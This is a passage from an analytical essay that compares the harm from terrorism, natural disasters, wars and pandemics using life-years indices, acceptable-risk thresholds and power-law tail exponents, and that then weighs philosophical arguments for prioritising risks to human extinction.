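Wilson and Noy checked whether their assumptions about injuries and damage could explain the gap. When they assumed that people injured by terrorists lose all their welfare for three years, instead of 5.4% of it, terrorism still did only about 4% as much harm as disasters. Setting the loss of welfare, the recovery time and the share of time not spent working to their highest possible values raised this to 8%. These tests are less demanding than they sound, because injuries and damage make up less than 2% of the terrorism total to begin with.

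The choice of events and years makes much more difference.

| Version of the comparison | Disasters (million life-years) | Terrorism (million life-years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 456 | 19 | 24 |
| Deaths only | 253 | 19 | 14 |
| Smaller events included | 481 | 34 | 14 |
| 2012–2019 only | 34 | 9 | 4 |
| 2012–2019, smaller events included | 36 | 17 | 2 |

There is a good case for including the smaller events. The minimum of ten deaths or 100 injuries removed 95% of the attacks but only 70% of the disasters, partly because START divides events more finely than EM-DAT does. Wilson and Noy also say that both databases were arguably at their most accurate in 2012–2019. With smaller events included, disasters did about twice as much harm as terrorism in those years, far less than 24 times as much.

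Damage, which accounts for 44% of the disaster total, is the weakest part of the index. PreventionWeb objects that treating extra work to rebuild a city as equivalent to a shortened life is "somewhat reductive". Results for individual attacks support this objection. In 2001 an attack on Sri Lanka's main airport killed 21 people and destroyed five planes. The index gives it 106,000 life-years, almost as many as the 113,000 for the massacre at Camp Speicher, which killed at least 1,570 people. Someone who ranks dangers by deaths shouldn't accept that result. If damage also made up 44% of the disaster total in 2012–2019, deaths and injuries alone would come to about 20 million life-years for disasters and 17 million for terrorism.

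The databases are also missing many figures. EM-DAT has no death toll for 29% of its disasters and no injury figure for 75%, compared with 6% and 9% of the attacks in START's database. Wilson and Noy conclude that they have probably underestimated the gap between disasters and terrorism. That seems right for deaths, since EM-DAT also misses many heatwaves in sub-Saharan Africa and most indirect deaths from drought. It is less clear for damage, because EM-DAT is meant to include indirect economic losses, such as lost business, while START counts only what an attack destroys.

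Errors in the death tolls of the largest disasters probably matter more than the omission of small disasters, because the ten largest account for a third of the disaster total. Wilson and Noy use a toll of about 222,600 for Haiti's 2010 earthquake. Replacing this with the lowest published estimate, 46,000, would remove about 12 million life-years, which is less than 3% of the disaster total but nearly two-thirds of the total for terrorism.

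### Terrorism as an acceptable risk

Mueller and Stewart compare the risk to each person instead of the total harm. They divide the yearly deaths from a danger by the number of people exposed to it. The table gives some of the results from *Terrorism and Bathtubs*.

| Cause of death | Place and period | Yearly chance of dying |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | United States, 2015 | 1 in 545 |
| Traffic accidents | United States, 2014 | 1 in 9,500 |
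| Homicide | United States, 2014 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Terrorism | Northern Ireland, 1970–2015 | 1 in 52,000 |
| Terrorism | United States, 2001 | 1 in 101,000 |
| Natural disasters | United States, 1999–2008 | 1 in 480,000 |
| Drowning in a bath | United States, 2011 | 1 in 725,000 |
| Terrorism | Western Europe, 1970–2016 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Terrorism | United States, 1970–2016 | 1 in 4 million |
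| Lightning | United States, 2006–2015 | 1 in 9.8 million |
| Terrorism | United States, 2002–2016 | 1 in 39 million |

*Hardly Existential* (Mueller and Stewart, 2010) compares figures like these with the limits that safety regulators use. In Britain and Japan, a nuclear site should not expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above one in a million. The Australian state of New South Wales applies the same limit to hazardous industry near homes. A review of 132 American decisions about cancer-causing substances found that agencies always acted when the yearly risk was above one in 700,000.

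They derive three ranges from such rules. Regulators treat a yearly risk above one in 10,000, or perhaps one in 100,000, as unacceptable. They treat a risk below one in a million, or one in two million, as acceptable, and further precautions are worthwhile only if they cost very little. Risks between those limits are tolerable, but worth reducing if the cost is fairly low.

The risk of dying from terrorism in the United States is well within the acceptable range. For the annual risk to reach one in 100,000, deaths would have to rise 35-fold, which would mean at least one attack like September 11 every year. Mueller and Stewart compare terrorism with a disease that kills six Americans a year, about as many as Islamist terrorists have killed in the country annually, on average, since September 11. A scientist would probably not get a grant to study such a disease. According to Our World in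 Data's *Is it fair to compare terrorism and disaster with other causes*, terrorists would have to kill more than 30,000 Americans in a year to account for 1% of deaths in the country.

The same method, applied to the whole world, divides the yearly deaths in the first table by 8.2 billion people. A person's yearly risk of death is then about one in 5,000 to 12,000 from pandemics, one in 33,000 from war (in 2025), one in 265,000 from earthquakes and one in 1.5 million from terrorism, which is the only one of these risks in the acceptable range.

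But in some places the risk from terrorism is much higher than the average over a large population. Terrorists killed 846 people in Burkina Faso in 2025, or one in 28,000 of its population of about 24 million. That is nearly twice the average yearly risk in Northern Ireland from 1970 to 2015. Mueller and Stewart would classify much of this violence as insurgency rather than terrorism. Excluding the soldiers and police who were killed lowers the risk to about one in 118,000, still far above what regulators accept.

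The limits also fit terrorism poorly. Most apply to a single source of danger, such as one reactor or chemical plant, and a country may have hundreds of these, so the limits don't show how many deaths a whole country should accept from all attacks combined. Many regulators also set stricter limits for accidents that could kill many people at once. Critics of the comparison with bathtubs add that terrorists spread fear and plan further killings.

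### Which years to count

The risk of dying from terrorism in the United States was almost 400 times higher in 2001 than in an average year from 2002 to 2016. Deaths from disasters vary as much from year to year. In an example from Slate Star Codex, the yearly average of earthquake deaths in Haiti is enormous if the count begins on 11 January 2010, but almost zero if it begins two days later.

Longer periods reduce the problem but don't remove it. The fifty years in Wilson and Noy's study include the Tangshan earthquake, the 1970 cyclone in Bangladesh and the Ethiopian famine of the 1980s. The eight years from 2012 include no disaster as large as those, but they do include the peak of Islamic State's killing. The average annual loss from disasters was about 9 million life-years over the full period and 4 million from 2012, while the loss from terrorism was 0.4 million over the full period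 and 1.1 million from 2012. Neither period is obviously the better guide. The longer one includes more large disasters, but many of them happened before countries such as Bangladesh had good storm warnings and shelters. Even fifty years can easily pass without one of the rarest and worst events.

### Wars and pandemics missing from the comparison

The EM-DAT disaster database excludes war and covers epidemics poorly, so Wilson and Noy's study leaves out most of the deaths from the two largest dangers. Wilson and Noy count 253 million life-years lost to disaster deaths, or about 4 million people at roughly 65 years each. HIV/AIDS has killed about ten times as many people.

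Their study also ends just before COVID-19. *Years of life lost to COVID-19 in 81 countries* estimates that the disease had taken 20.5 million years of life by 6 January 2021, slightly more than terrorism took in fifty years. The real difference is much larger because the two studies measure life-years differently. The COVID-19 study used the ages of the dead, many of whom were old, and found an average loss of 16 years. Wilson and Noy's method would assign each of them the median age, with perhaps 50 years left to live, and give a total above 60 million.

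*Years of Life Lost to COVID‐19 and Related Mortality Indicators* points out that a large total of years of life lost is hard to interpret on its own, because everyone who dies, at whatever age, could have lived longer, so the total is never zero. Dividing it by the population makes it more meaningful.

The total also depends heavily on which kinds of harm researchers count. *A Comprehensive Measure of Lifeyears Lost due to COVID‐19 in 2020* (Doan and Noy, 2021) applied Noy's index to the pandemic's first year. *The price we've paid for the pandemic* (Noy and Doan, 2021) reports that COVID-19 did more harm than all the world's natural disasters in any of the previous 20 years. Most of that harm was economic, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *New publication*. An earlier calculation in VoxEU put the harm from natural disasters at almost 42 million life-years a year between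 1980 and 2012, more than four times the yearly average in Wilson and Noy's study. One likely reason is that the index normally counts everyone a disaster affects, including people who lose their homes, but Wilson and Noy counted only the injured because START has no figures for people affected in other ways.

Including wars and pandemics would make terrorism look even smaller, which supports the view that it receives too much attention. But it also weakens the case for moving money from terrorism to natural disasters, because a ranking by deaths would put pandemics and war ahead of natural disasters. Anyone who applied this ranking consistently would also have to put cancer and other common diseases first. Cancer killed 589,000 Americans in 2015, far more than any of the six dangers kills in the United States in a normal year.

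### From total deaths to the next dollar

A large death toll shows that there are many lives to save, but not how many an extra dollar would save. A simple model shows when attention *should* follow the toll. Suppose that each doubling of spending on a danger prevents the same fraction of its deaths. Then:

deaths prevented by one more dollar ≈ k × D ÷ s

where D is the number of deaths the danger causes, s is what people already spend against it, and k measures how well the remedies work. A government saves the most lives when an extra dollar prevents the same number of deaths everywhere. Otherwise it could save more by moving money from one danger to another. If k is the same for every danger, this happens when spending is proportional to deaths, exactly as the view recommends.

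But k differs widely between dangers. Astronomers have removed most of the expected casualties from asteroids, whereas nobody knows how to stop a supereruption, so money can only help people survive one. Ranking such dangers by deaths alone would often direct additional spending to the wrong ones.

How much is already spent on each danger also matters. Wilson and Noy cite $2.8 trillion of American spending on counterterrorism from 2002 to 2017, against $15 billion over 30 years from a federal grant programme that reduces disaster damage. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance, since 60% of the larger figure went on emergency and overseas operations, including wars, and the smaller covers only one programme. Still, if spending relative to harm is many times higher for terrorism than for disasters, an extra dollar probably does more good against disasters, unless counterterrorism measures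 work much better.

Wilson and Noy recommend spending more on disasters than on terrorism, but they don't propose cutting counterterrorism, partly because it may be why terrorists have killed so few people. They also accept that governments would need to know what else the money could achieve before deciding to spend much more on disasters.

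## The case for ranking dangers by their rarest and largest events

Some writers think it is a mistake to rank dangers by recorded deaths, because the events that matter most may be too rare to appear in the record. For example, falling televisions and furniture have killed at least as many Americans as terrorists have since September 11, according to a newspaper article that Slate Star Codex discusses. But furniture can't kill a million people at once, while terrorists with a nuclear weapon might, and several pandemics have.

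### The objection to averages

The blogger Scott Alexander has a friend who strongly supports the American war on terror. The friend worries more about a group that steals a nuclear weapon and kills three million people than about a bomber who kills three, or even the hijackers who killed three thousand. One such nuclear attack a century would kill an average of 30,000 people a year (3,000,000 ÷ 100), more than five times as many as terrorism killed in 2025.

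The journalist Justin Fox makes a similar complaint in BloombergQuint's *Stop Telling Me How Dangerous My Bathtub Is*. Anderson (2017), in *The Bathtub Fallacy and Risks of Terrorism*, sets out his statistical argument. Household accidents are numerous, small and unrelated, so the yearly total hardly changes. Terrorism has a heavy tail, so even fifty years of data may be a poor guide to next year. Fox compares this problem to American house prices, which had not fallen nationally for more than fifty years before 2006. He quotes the risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff: "People who just look at the average are doing the analysis wrong."

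Human height has a thin tail, meaning that some people are twice as tall as others but nobody is ten times as tall. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* describes what would happen if Americans' heights followed a power law with about the same average. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. A researcher who measured a few hundred people would not know that anyone that tall existed.

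Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argue that some risks shouldn't be compared by one person's chance of dying. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and colleagues had compared the daily risk of death from the disease for people under 65 in many badly hit places with the risk of driving 13 to 101 miles. Taleb and colleagues dispute the figures, but their main objection is that the two risks grow differently. An infected person can infect several others, so deaths from a disease multiply. Road deaths only add up, because one car crash doesn't cause crashes in the next town, and a year with a hundred times the usual number is practically impossible. Two risks can therefore be equal for one person today but differ greatly in the harm they could do to a country.

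For dangers that multiply and could overwhelm a whole society, Taleb and colleagues want governments to demand evidence of safety rather than wait for evidence of harm. They point to the Netherlands, which designs its dykes for extreme floods rather than for the average sea level. Pandemics clearly belong in this group, and wars arguably do too, because they can draw in one country after another. Most terrorism doesn't, because a bomb kills only the people near it, so this argument gives little reason to worry about terrorists unless they use a contagious disease.

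### Replies to the objection

Mueller and Stewart answer that uneven death tolls don't prevent sensible analysis. Tornado deaths can vary twentyfold from one year to the next, and researchers still study them with ordinary statistics. Mueller and Stewart also regard September 11 as an aberration, because hardly any other attack has done a tenth as much total damage. That argument is less convincing for deaths alone, because when they wrote in 2018, at least seven other attacks had each killed more than 500 people.

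Taleb argues more broadly in *The Black Swan* that rare shocks produce almost everything important in social life. In *The curse of the Black Swan*, Mueller and Stewart (2016) accuse him of selection bias because he defines a Black Swan partly by its extreme impact, which excludes shocks that changed little. Their main example is the 1985 bombing of an Air India flight from Canada, which killed 329 people, 280 of them Canadians. Relative to population, Canada lost about as many people as the United States did on September 11. Canada tightened airport security and opened a police investigation, whereas the United States invaded Afghanistan and later Iraq. Mueller and Stewart conclude that a shock's impact depends mainly on how people react to it.

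This is a good answer to Taleb's claim about history, but it doesn't settle how to rank dangers by deaths. The Black Death killed tens of millions of people because plague is lethal and contagious, and restraint by medieval governments would not have made it a minor event.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock runs forecasting tournaments, which Taleb and colleagues dismiss as useless for extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that a policy of precaution still depends on judgements of probability. Governments can't afford to prepare fully for every imaginable disaster, so they must decide which ones are too unlikely to prepare for. Otherwise anyone could block genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator by describing a frightening enough disaster.

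They illustrate the trade-off with a rough model of skilled forecasters. To catch 84% of real threats, these forecasters have to raise the alarm for 50% of false ones. To catch 99%, they have to raise it for 90% of false ones. Tetlock and colleagues concede that forecasting skill may fade as events become rarer, and that nobody has tested how rare events must be before it disappears. Their tournaments mostly used questions with a 10% to 90% chance of a yes answer, which is very different from estimating the chance of a war that kills a billion people.

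### How a power law divides the deaths

To find out whether rare events really account for most of the deaths, researchers need to know how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. The economist Robin Hanson uses a power law for this. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, writes the chance that an event kills more than s people as

P(S > s) = k × s^(−α)

where k reflects how common the events are overall and α is the tail exponent. If α is 1, events that kill more than 1,000 people are a tenth as common as events that kill more than 100. If α is 2, they are a hundredth as common.

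The expected deaths from events of a given size depend on both their frequency and the number of people each one kills. Differentiating the formula gives the density of events of size x, which is kα × x^(−α−1). Multiplying by x deaths and adding up all sizes between s and 10s gives

expected deaths = ∫ x × kα × x^(−α−1) dx = [kα ÷ (1 − α)] × [10^(1−α) − 1] × s^(1−α)

for any α other than 1. Only the last factor depends on s. Expected deaths in each tenfold band of sizes therefore grow as s^(1−α), and moving up one band multiplies them by 10^(1−α).

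Simple arithmetic gives the same result. With α = 1.4, events ten times as large are about 25 times as rare (10^1.4). Each kills ten times as many people, so the larger band has 10 ÷ 25, or 0.4, times as many expected deaths. With α = 0.41, events ten times as large are only 2.6 times as rare, so the larger band has 3.9 times as many expected deaths. At α = 1, they are ten times as rare, so every band has the same number of expected deaths.

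When the exponent is below one, each larger band adds more deaths than the one before, so the average would be infinite if events could be of any size. An event can't kill more people than exist, but the average from a short record can still be far too low. The average is also hard to estimate when the exponent is slightly above one. Taleb and colleagues calculate that at α = 1.13, a researcher would need about 100 trillion observations to get an average as reliable as one from 30 observations with a normal distribution (a bell curve).

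### Which dangers have the heaviest tails

Hanson collected exponents (α) from earlier studies of deaths. The exponent is 1.4 for terrorist attacks, 0.41 for wars and earthquakes, and 0.26 for plagues. The table shows how each danger's expected deaths change with the size of the event, with expected deaths from events that kill 10 to 100 people set to 1.

| Deaths in one event | Terrorism (α = 1.4) | Wars and earthquakes (α = 0.41) | Plagues (α = 0.26) |
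|---|---|---|---|
| 10–100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100–1,000 | 0.40 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 0.16 | 15 | 30 |
| 10,000–100,000 | 0.06 | 59 | 166 |
| 100,000–1 million | 0.03 | 229 | 912 |
| 1–10 million | 0.01 | 891 | 5,012 |

These numbers show how the expected deaths from each danger are divided between small and large events. They don't show that plagues kill 500,000 times as many people as terrorism. Small attacks account for most of the expected deaths from terrorism. If the power law held at every size, attacks that kill more than a million people would account for about 1% of all expected deaths from attacks that kill at least ten. For wars and plagues, the largest events account for nearly all of the expected deaths.

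The ten deadliest terrorist attacks account for only a few per cent of terrorism deaths, while in the simulation by Madhav and colleagues, the largest 1.4% of outbreaks account for 68% of pandemic deaths.

Hanson concludes that people who are willing to spend money on guarding against small wars or epidemics should be willing to spend far more on guarding against very large ones. He worries less about terrorism, floods (which have an exponent of 1.35) and tornadoes (1.4). Terrorist attacks have the same exponent as tornadoes, which supports Mueller and Stewart's comparison of the two.

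On past data, the objection to ranking dangers by average deaths favours wars and plagues, though people often use it to defend spending on terrorism. Wars and plagues rank far above terrorism by recorded deaths, and the record is more likely to understate their averages. Supereruptions also rank higher under this approach than by recorded deaths. Asteroid impacts rise much less, because astronomers have ruled out most of the danger from large ones. A danger with a heavy tail can still be small overall, because the tail makes its largest events important only relative to its smaller ones.

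Hanson's figure for plagues is less reliable than his figure for terrorism. It comes from outbreaks of measles and whooping cough, childhood diseases to which many adults were already immune. A new virus to which nobody is immune could spread quite differently.

The exponent also depends on what researchers measure. Earthquake energy has an exponent of about one, but earthquake deaths have an exponent of 0.41, so the deadliest earthquakes are more common than energy alone would suggest. Hanson thinks this may be because large disasters break down the cooperation people depend on, though he acknowledges that the numbers don't prove it. Another likely reason is that people are concentrated in cities, so the death toll depends heavily on where an earthquake strikes.

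### Two ways to report the exponent

Many papers report the exponent of the density, which is α + 1, and often call that α too. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) gives exponents of 1.54 to 1.64 for wars and other armed conflicts. Subtracting one gives an α of 0.54 to 0.64, which means that large wars account for most of the deaths. A reader who mistook the published exponents for α would conclude that small wars do.

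The table converts the main published figures to α. The last column shows the expected deaths from each band as a multiple of those from the band one-tenth as large.

| Events | Source | Published exponent | α | Multiplier per band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wars | Hanson | 0.41 | 0.41 | 3.9 |
| Wars and armed conflicts | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | 1.54–1.64 | 0.54–0.64 | 2.3–2.9 |
| Earthquakes | Hanson | 0.41 | 0.41 | 3.9 |
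| Earthquakes | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | 1.51 | 0.51 | 3.1 |
| All disasters in EM-DAT | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | 1.48 | 0.48 | 3.3 |
| Terrorist attacks since 1968 | *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* | 2.38 | 1.38 | 0.4 |
| International terrorist attacks | Clauset and Woodard | 1.93 | 0.93 | 1.2 |

The studies of wars and earthquakes give different exponents, but all are well below one. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti found similar exponents for storms and wildfires, and they treat terrorist attacks as the exception.

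International attacks, in which the attackers and the target come from different countries, are a partial exception among terrorist attacks. They made up only 12% of the deadly attacks that Clauset and Woodard studied, but their exponent is slightly below one, so large attacks account for somewhat more of the expected deaths than small ones. The objection to averages is therefore more reasonable in a country that mainly fears attackers from abroad. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* also found a heavier tail in rich countries (α = 1.02) than elsewhere (α = 1.51) when it counted injuries as well as deaths.

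The 19 chemical and biological attacks had an α of only about 0.5 on the same measure. One of them, the release of the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo underground, accounted for about 96% of the casualties. An exponent based on so few events is of little use for predicting how severe the next attack might be.

### Whether September 11 was a fluke

A heavy tail makes September 11 less surprising than it might seem. Clauset and Woodard asked how likely it was that at least one attack of that size would happen anywhere in the world between 1968 and 2007. They used 13,274 deadly attacks and counted only the deaths in New York, so an attack had to kill at least 2,749 people to qualify. Their method had five steps:

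1. Remove September 11 from the data.
2. Draw a new set of attacks at random from the rest, allowing the same attack to appear more than once.
3. Fit a curve to the attacks in that set that killed at least ten people.
4. Use the curve to calculate the chance that at least one attack would kill 2,749 people or more.
5. Repeat this thousands of times and average the results.

A power law gave a 30% chance of an attack as large as September 11, or 35% when Clauset and Woodard also let the ten-death threshold vary. A log-normal curve, in which the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve, gave 11%, and a third curve gave 19%. Statistical tests couldn't show which of the three was right, so they gave a range of 11% to 35%. The uncertainty is wider than that, because the 35% estimate alone had a 90% confidence interval of 18% to 67%. Still, all three curves suggest that such an attack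 was unlikely but not extraordinary.

The same power law gives little support to Alexander's friend. At the average rate of attacks in those forty years, an attack that kills at least 2,749 people happens about once in 110 years, but one that kills three million happens about once in two million years. At the much higher rate of attacks in 2007, one that kills three million still happens only once in roughly 300,000 years. Anyone who expects such an attack once a century must therefore believe that new weapons will break the pattern of past attacks.

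Clauset and Woodard also estimated the chance of another attack as large as September 11 between 2012 and 2021. They put it at 4–12% if terrorists carried out about 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% with 2,000, and 64–94% with 10,000. No attack that large took place, and the deadliest, at Camp Speicher, killed about 1,700 people. The decade probably had more deadly attacks than the middle scenario assumed, since START recorded nearly 17,000 attacks in 2014 alone, although many killed nobody. The absence of an attack as large as September 11 counts slightly against the heavier-tailed curves, but one decade is too little to refute a forecast of 19–46%.

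### Doubts about the terrorism estimates

Clauset and Woodard's method assumes that attacks are independent and that the underlying pattern stays the same, which they accept can't be true over very long periods. White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, uses assassinations of American presidents to illustrate the problem. A forecaster in 1864 would have seen no assassinations and expected none, but assassins killed three of the next ten presidents by 1901. A forecaster in 1902 who relied on those forty years would have expected several more in the twentieth century, but there was only one.

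White also points out that the period chosen affects how frightening the same risk sounds. A chance of 11% to 35% over forty years seems ominous, while the equivalent daily chance, around one in 100,000, seems trivial.

Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the true chance of a catastrophic attack. They generated 1,000 sets of 1,000 attacks in several ways and calculated a 90% confidence interval for each set. The intervals should have contained the true chance about 90% of the time. They did so in four of the six tests, but in the other two they contained it only 64% and 71% of the time. In the 71% test, the method tended to find a heavier tail than the data had. These results suggest that the true uncertainty may be larger than the published intervals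 indicate.

The exponent for terrorism also shifted, from about 1 before 1998 to 1.5 afterwards, according to *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*. Terrorists may not have changed their behaviour, because new managers took over the database in 1998 and began to include many more domestic attacks. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti note that estimates for shorter periods ranged from 0.75 to 1.75. At 0.75, each tenfold larger band adds 1.8 times as many expected deaths as the band below it, and at 1.75 it adds less than a fifth as many. The long-run figure of 1.4 is the best available, but it averages periods in which the balance between small and large attacks may have been quite different.

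### Whether epidemics follow a power law

Taleb's case for treating pandemics as a special danger rests partly on a study of 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, in which he and Cirillo concluded that the exponent α is below one. In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), Corral reanalysed the same data and found an α of about 0.34 for epidemics that killed more than roughly 33,000 people. This is fairly close to Hanson's 0.26, although the diseases are very different. But a log-normal curve fitted at least as well, and it covered all 72 epidemics. When Corral generated artificial epidemics from that curve, he couldn't tell their statistics apart from those of the real ones.

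The choice of curve matters a lot in theory, because the average death toll is infinite under the power law and finite under the log-normal. It matters less for deciding which epidemics to fear. If both curves stop at 8.2 billion deaths, roughly the number of people alive, Corral's power law puts about 78% of expected deaths in epidemics that kill more than a tenth of humanity, and his log-normal curve puts about half there. Preparing only for epidemics of ordinary size would be a mistake under either curve.

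A more serious problem is that the data are incomplete. The list has only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years after 2000. Medieval people surely had other large epidemics that the list leaves out. Taleb and colleagues defend the result by recalculating the exponent with random subsets of the epidemics, and it stays below one. Corral objects that this can't correct for unrecorded epidemics, because every subset has the same gaps. When he used only epidemics from 1485 to 2000, for which the records seem more complete, he still found an exponent of 0.33. This is somewhat reassuring, but the smaller set has only 50 epidemics.

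In the simulation by Madhav and colleagues, yearly probabilities fall slowly between 1 million and 10 million deaths, implying an α of only about 0.2. They fall much faster between 25 million and 100 million, with an α of about 1. If the simulation is right, expected deaths stop rising with each larger band somewhere in the tens of millions, and Hanson's exponent exaggerates the importance of the very largest pandemics. Part of the difference may arise because the simulation includes vaccines and other countermeasures that people didn't have in most of the historical epidemics.

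### Limits on the largest events

A power law describes only the range of sizes that researchers have data for. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti fitted theirs to earthquakes that killed more than 1,000 people and to conflicts that killed more than 1,000 or 3,000, depending on the database. There are very few events at the upper end, so a curve can fit well there by chance. Hanson acknowledges that the exponents may not hold outside the range of the data, and that a log-normal curve might describe some disasters better.

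If the curve for wars kept an α of 0.41 up to the death of everyone alive, about three-quarters of the expected deaths would come from wars that kill more than 820 million people. Nobody has observed a war that large, and the Second World War killed at most a tenth as many. The advice to concentrate on the very largest wars therefore relies mainly on extrapolation, although the observed part of the curve is enough to show that wars like the Second World War matter far more than small ones.

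The extrapolation is certainly wrong for some dangers. Earthquakes have the same exponent as wars in Hanson's list, but the worst plausible earthquake would kill about a million people. The heavy tail is real up to that ceiling, but extrapolating past it counts deaths that no plausible earthquake would cause.

Such a ceiling can matter more than a modest difference in the exponent. With α = 0.41, raising the largest possible event from a million deaths to a billion multiplies expected deaths by about 59. Hanson estimates that earthquakes are about a third as frequent as wars of the same size. If wars could kill up to a billion people and earthquakes only a million, wars would cause almost 180 times as many expected deaths as earthquakes, despite their identical exponents. Nobody has found a comparable ceiling for wars or pandemics below the world's population.

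## The case for putting threats to human survival first

A war or a pandemic could in principle kill everyone. In a ranking by expected deaths, that outcome would count as 8.2 billion deaths, about 100 to 150 times as bad as the Second World War. Some philosophers think it would be far worse than that, because it would also prevent every later generation from existing.

Derek Parfit made this argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, though he expected most people to think the opposite. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. If 1% survive, their descendants could rebuild, and nearly everyone who will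 ever live may still be to come.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom wrote that the world wars, the Black Death and AIDS were terrible for their victims but "mere ripples" from the perspective of humanity as a whole, because none of them changed the long-term fate of the species. He added that people learned to cope with epidemics and dangerous machines by trial and error, but nobody could learn from human extinction. Toby Ord developed the case at book length in *The Precipice* (2020).

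A rough calculation shows that even a tiny risk of extinction means a large expected loss of life. If the population stays near 8 billion and people live for 80 years, about 100 million people are born each year. A typical mammal species lasts very roughly a million years, and humans have existed for at least 200,000. If they survive another 800,000 years, 80 trillion more people will be born. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 80 million lives, near the top of the range of death toll estimates for the Second World War. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom used a longer future, with 10¹⁶ people still to come. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save an expected 100 million lives.

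Human extinction is inevitable, if only because the universe will eventually become unable to support life. Hilary Greaves therefore argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the catastrophe is *premature* extinction. She also thinks that humans gradually evolving into a different species would not be a concern in itself.

### Whether people not yet born count

The argument treats the absence of future people as a loss. The philosopher Jan Narveson rejected this in the 1970s. He thought morality requires us to make people happy, but not to create more happy people. On this view, extinction would be terrible only for those who die, since someone who is never born can't miss anything. Similarly, many people don't think a couple who decide against having children have wronged the children they might have had.

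In Parfit's best-known reply, a government buries nuclear waste that will leak in 300 years. The policy also slightly changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after three centuries the people alive are different from those who would have lived under a safer policy. If morality concerned only harm to particular people, the government would have wronged nobody whose life was still worth living, a conclusion most people find absurd.

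The example shows that the welfare of future people matters even when their identity depends on the policy, but not that anyone has a duty to make sure they exist. A person can consistently want governments to store waste safely for whoever comes later and deny that an empty planet would be worse for the people who never lived. But even someone who gives no weight to future generations should count extinction as 8.2 billion deaths, so a substantial chance of it would still rank high.

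### How long the future might be

The figure of 80 trillion assumes that humanity will survive for a very long time if it avoids the next catastrophe. David Thorstad objects in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that this fits badly with the belief that the risk is high. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is r in every century. The average number of centuries that humanity would still survive is

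expected centuries = (1 − r) ÷ r

Ord puts the total risk this century at one in six. If it stayed that high every century, humanity would survive only five more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that average only to six, because the same danger would return in the next century. The gain is one century of human life, or about 10 billion people at present birth rates, which is 1/8,000 of 80 trillion.

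Ord answers that the present danger is temporary. In his view, humans have acquired the power to destroy themselves before learning to control it, and if they survive this period, the risk could fall and stay low. For humanity to have an average future of 800,000 years, the risk from all causes combined would have to fall a long way, to about one in 8,000 per century. The largest estimates of what is at stake therefore depend on the risk being high this century and much lower in later ones.

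### The use of very small probabilities

Multiplying a huge loss by a tiny probability can justify almost anything. Bostrom illustrated the problem in 2009 with an unarmed mugger who asks for a victim's wallet and promises to use magic powers to repay him with an enormous reward. However unlikely this is, the mugger can always name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Most people think the victim should refuse, but philosophers disagree about which rule would justify refusing.

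Ignoring every probability below some limit doesn't work well, because the same danger can fall above or below the limit depending on the period chosen. A yearly risk of one in a million, for example, becomes one in 10,000 over a century. Safety regulators also act on yearly risks of about one in a million.

The better objection is that nobody can measure whether a research programme has cut the risk of extinction by one part in a billion, whereas engineers can test the parts of a reactor and record how often they fail. An error in such an estimate could easily be larger than the estimate itself. Ord's largest figures are far from tiny, so the example of the mugger is not a good reply to them. It is a better reply to someone who defends a particular project by multiplying trillions of future lives by an invented reduction in risk.

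### What humanity's survival shows

The natural dangers are the easiest to assess, because humans have lived with them for a long time. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this record to limit the chance of extinction from all natural causes combined, including any that nobody has discovered. If the yearly risk is μ, the chance of surviving for t years is

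chance of survival = e^(−μt)

If the yearly risk of extinction had been one in 14,000, humans would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. A risk that high is almost impossible to reconcile with their survival. For each record of survival, the table gives the yearly risks at which the chance of lasting that long would be one in ten or one in a million.

| Record of survival | Yearly risk if survival was a one-in-ten event | Yearly risk if survival was a one-in-a-million event |
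|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, fossils from Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, fossils from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true risk could be much lower. Other evidence is consistent with these limits. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

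Survivorship bias is a problem, since a species that died out early would have no scientists to study its record. To test how much this could matter, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed that some further step, such as the development of language, had to happen before humans could do science. If that step could happen at any time, the limits change by less than a factor of two, even if the step was extremely unlikely in any given year. This is because, if humans usually died out within a thousand years, the few who became scientists would mostly have done so early and would see a short record.

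The limits are unreliable only if science almost had to take about 200,000 years to appear, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think is implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

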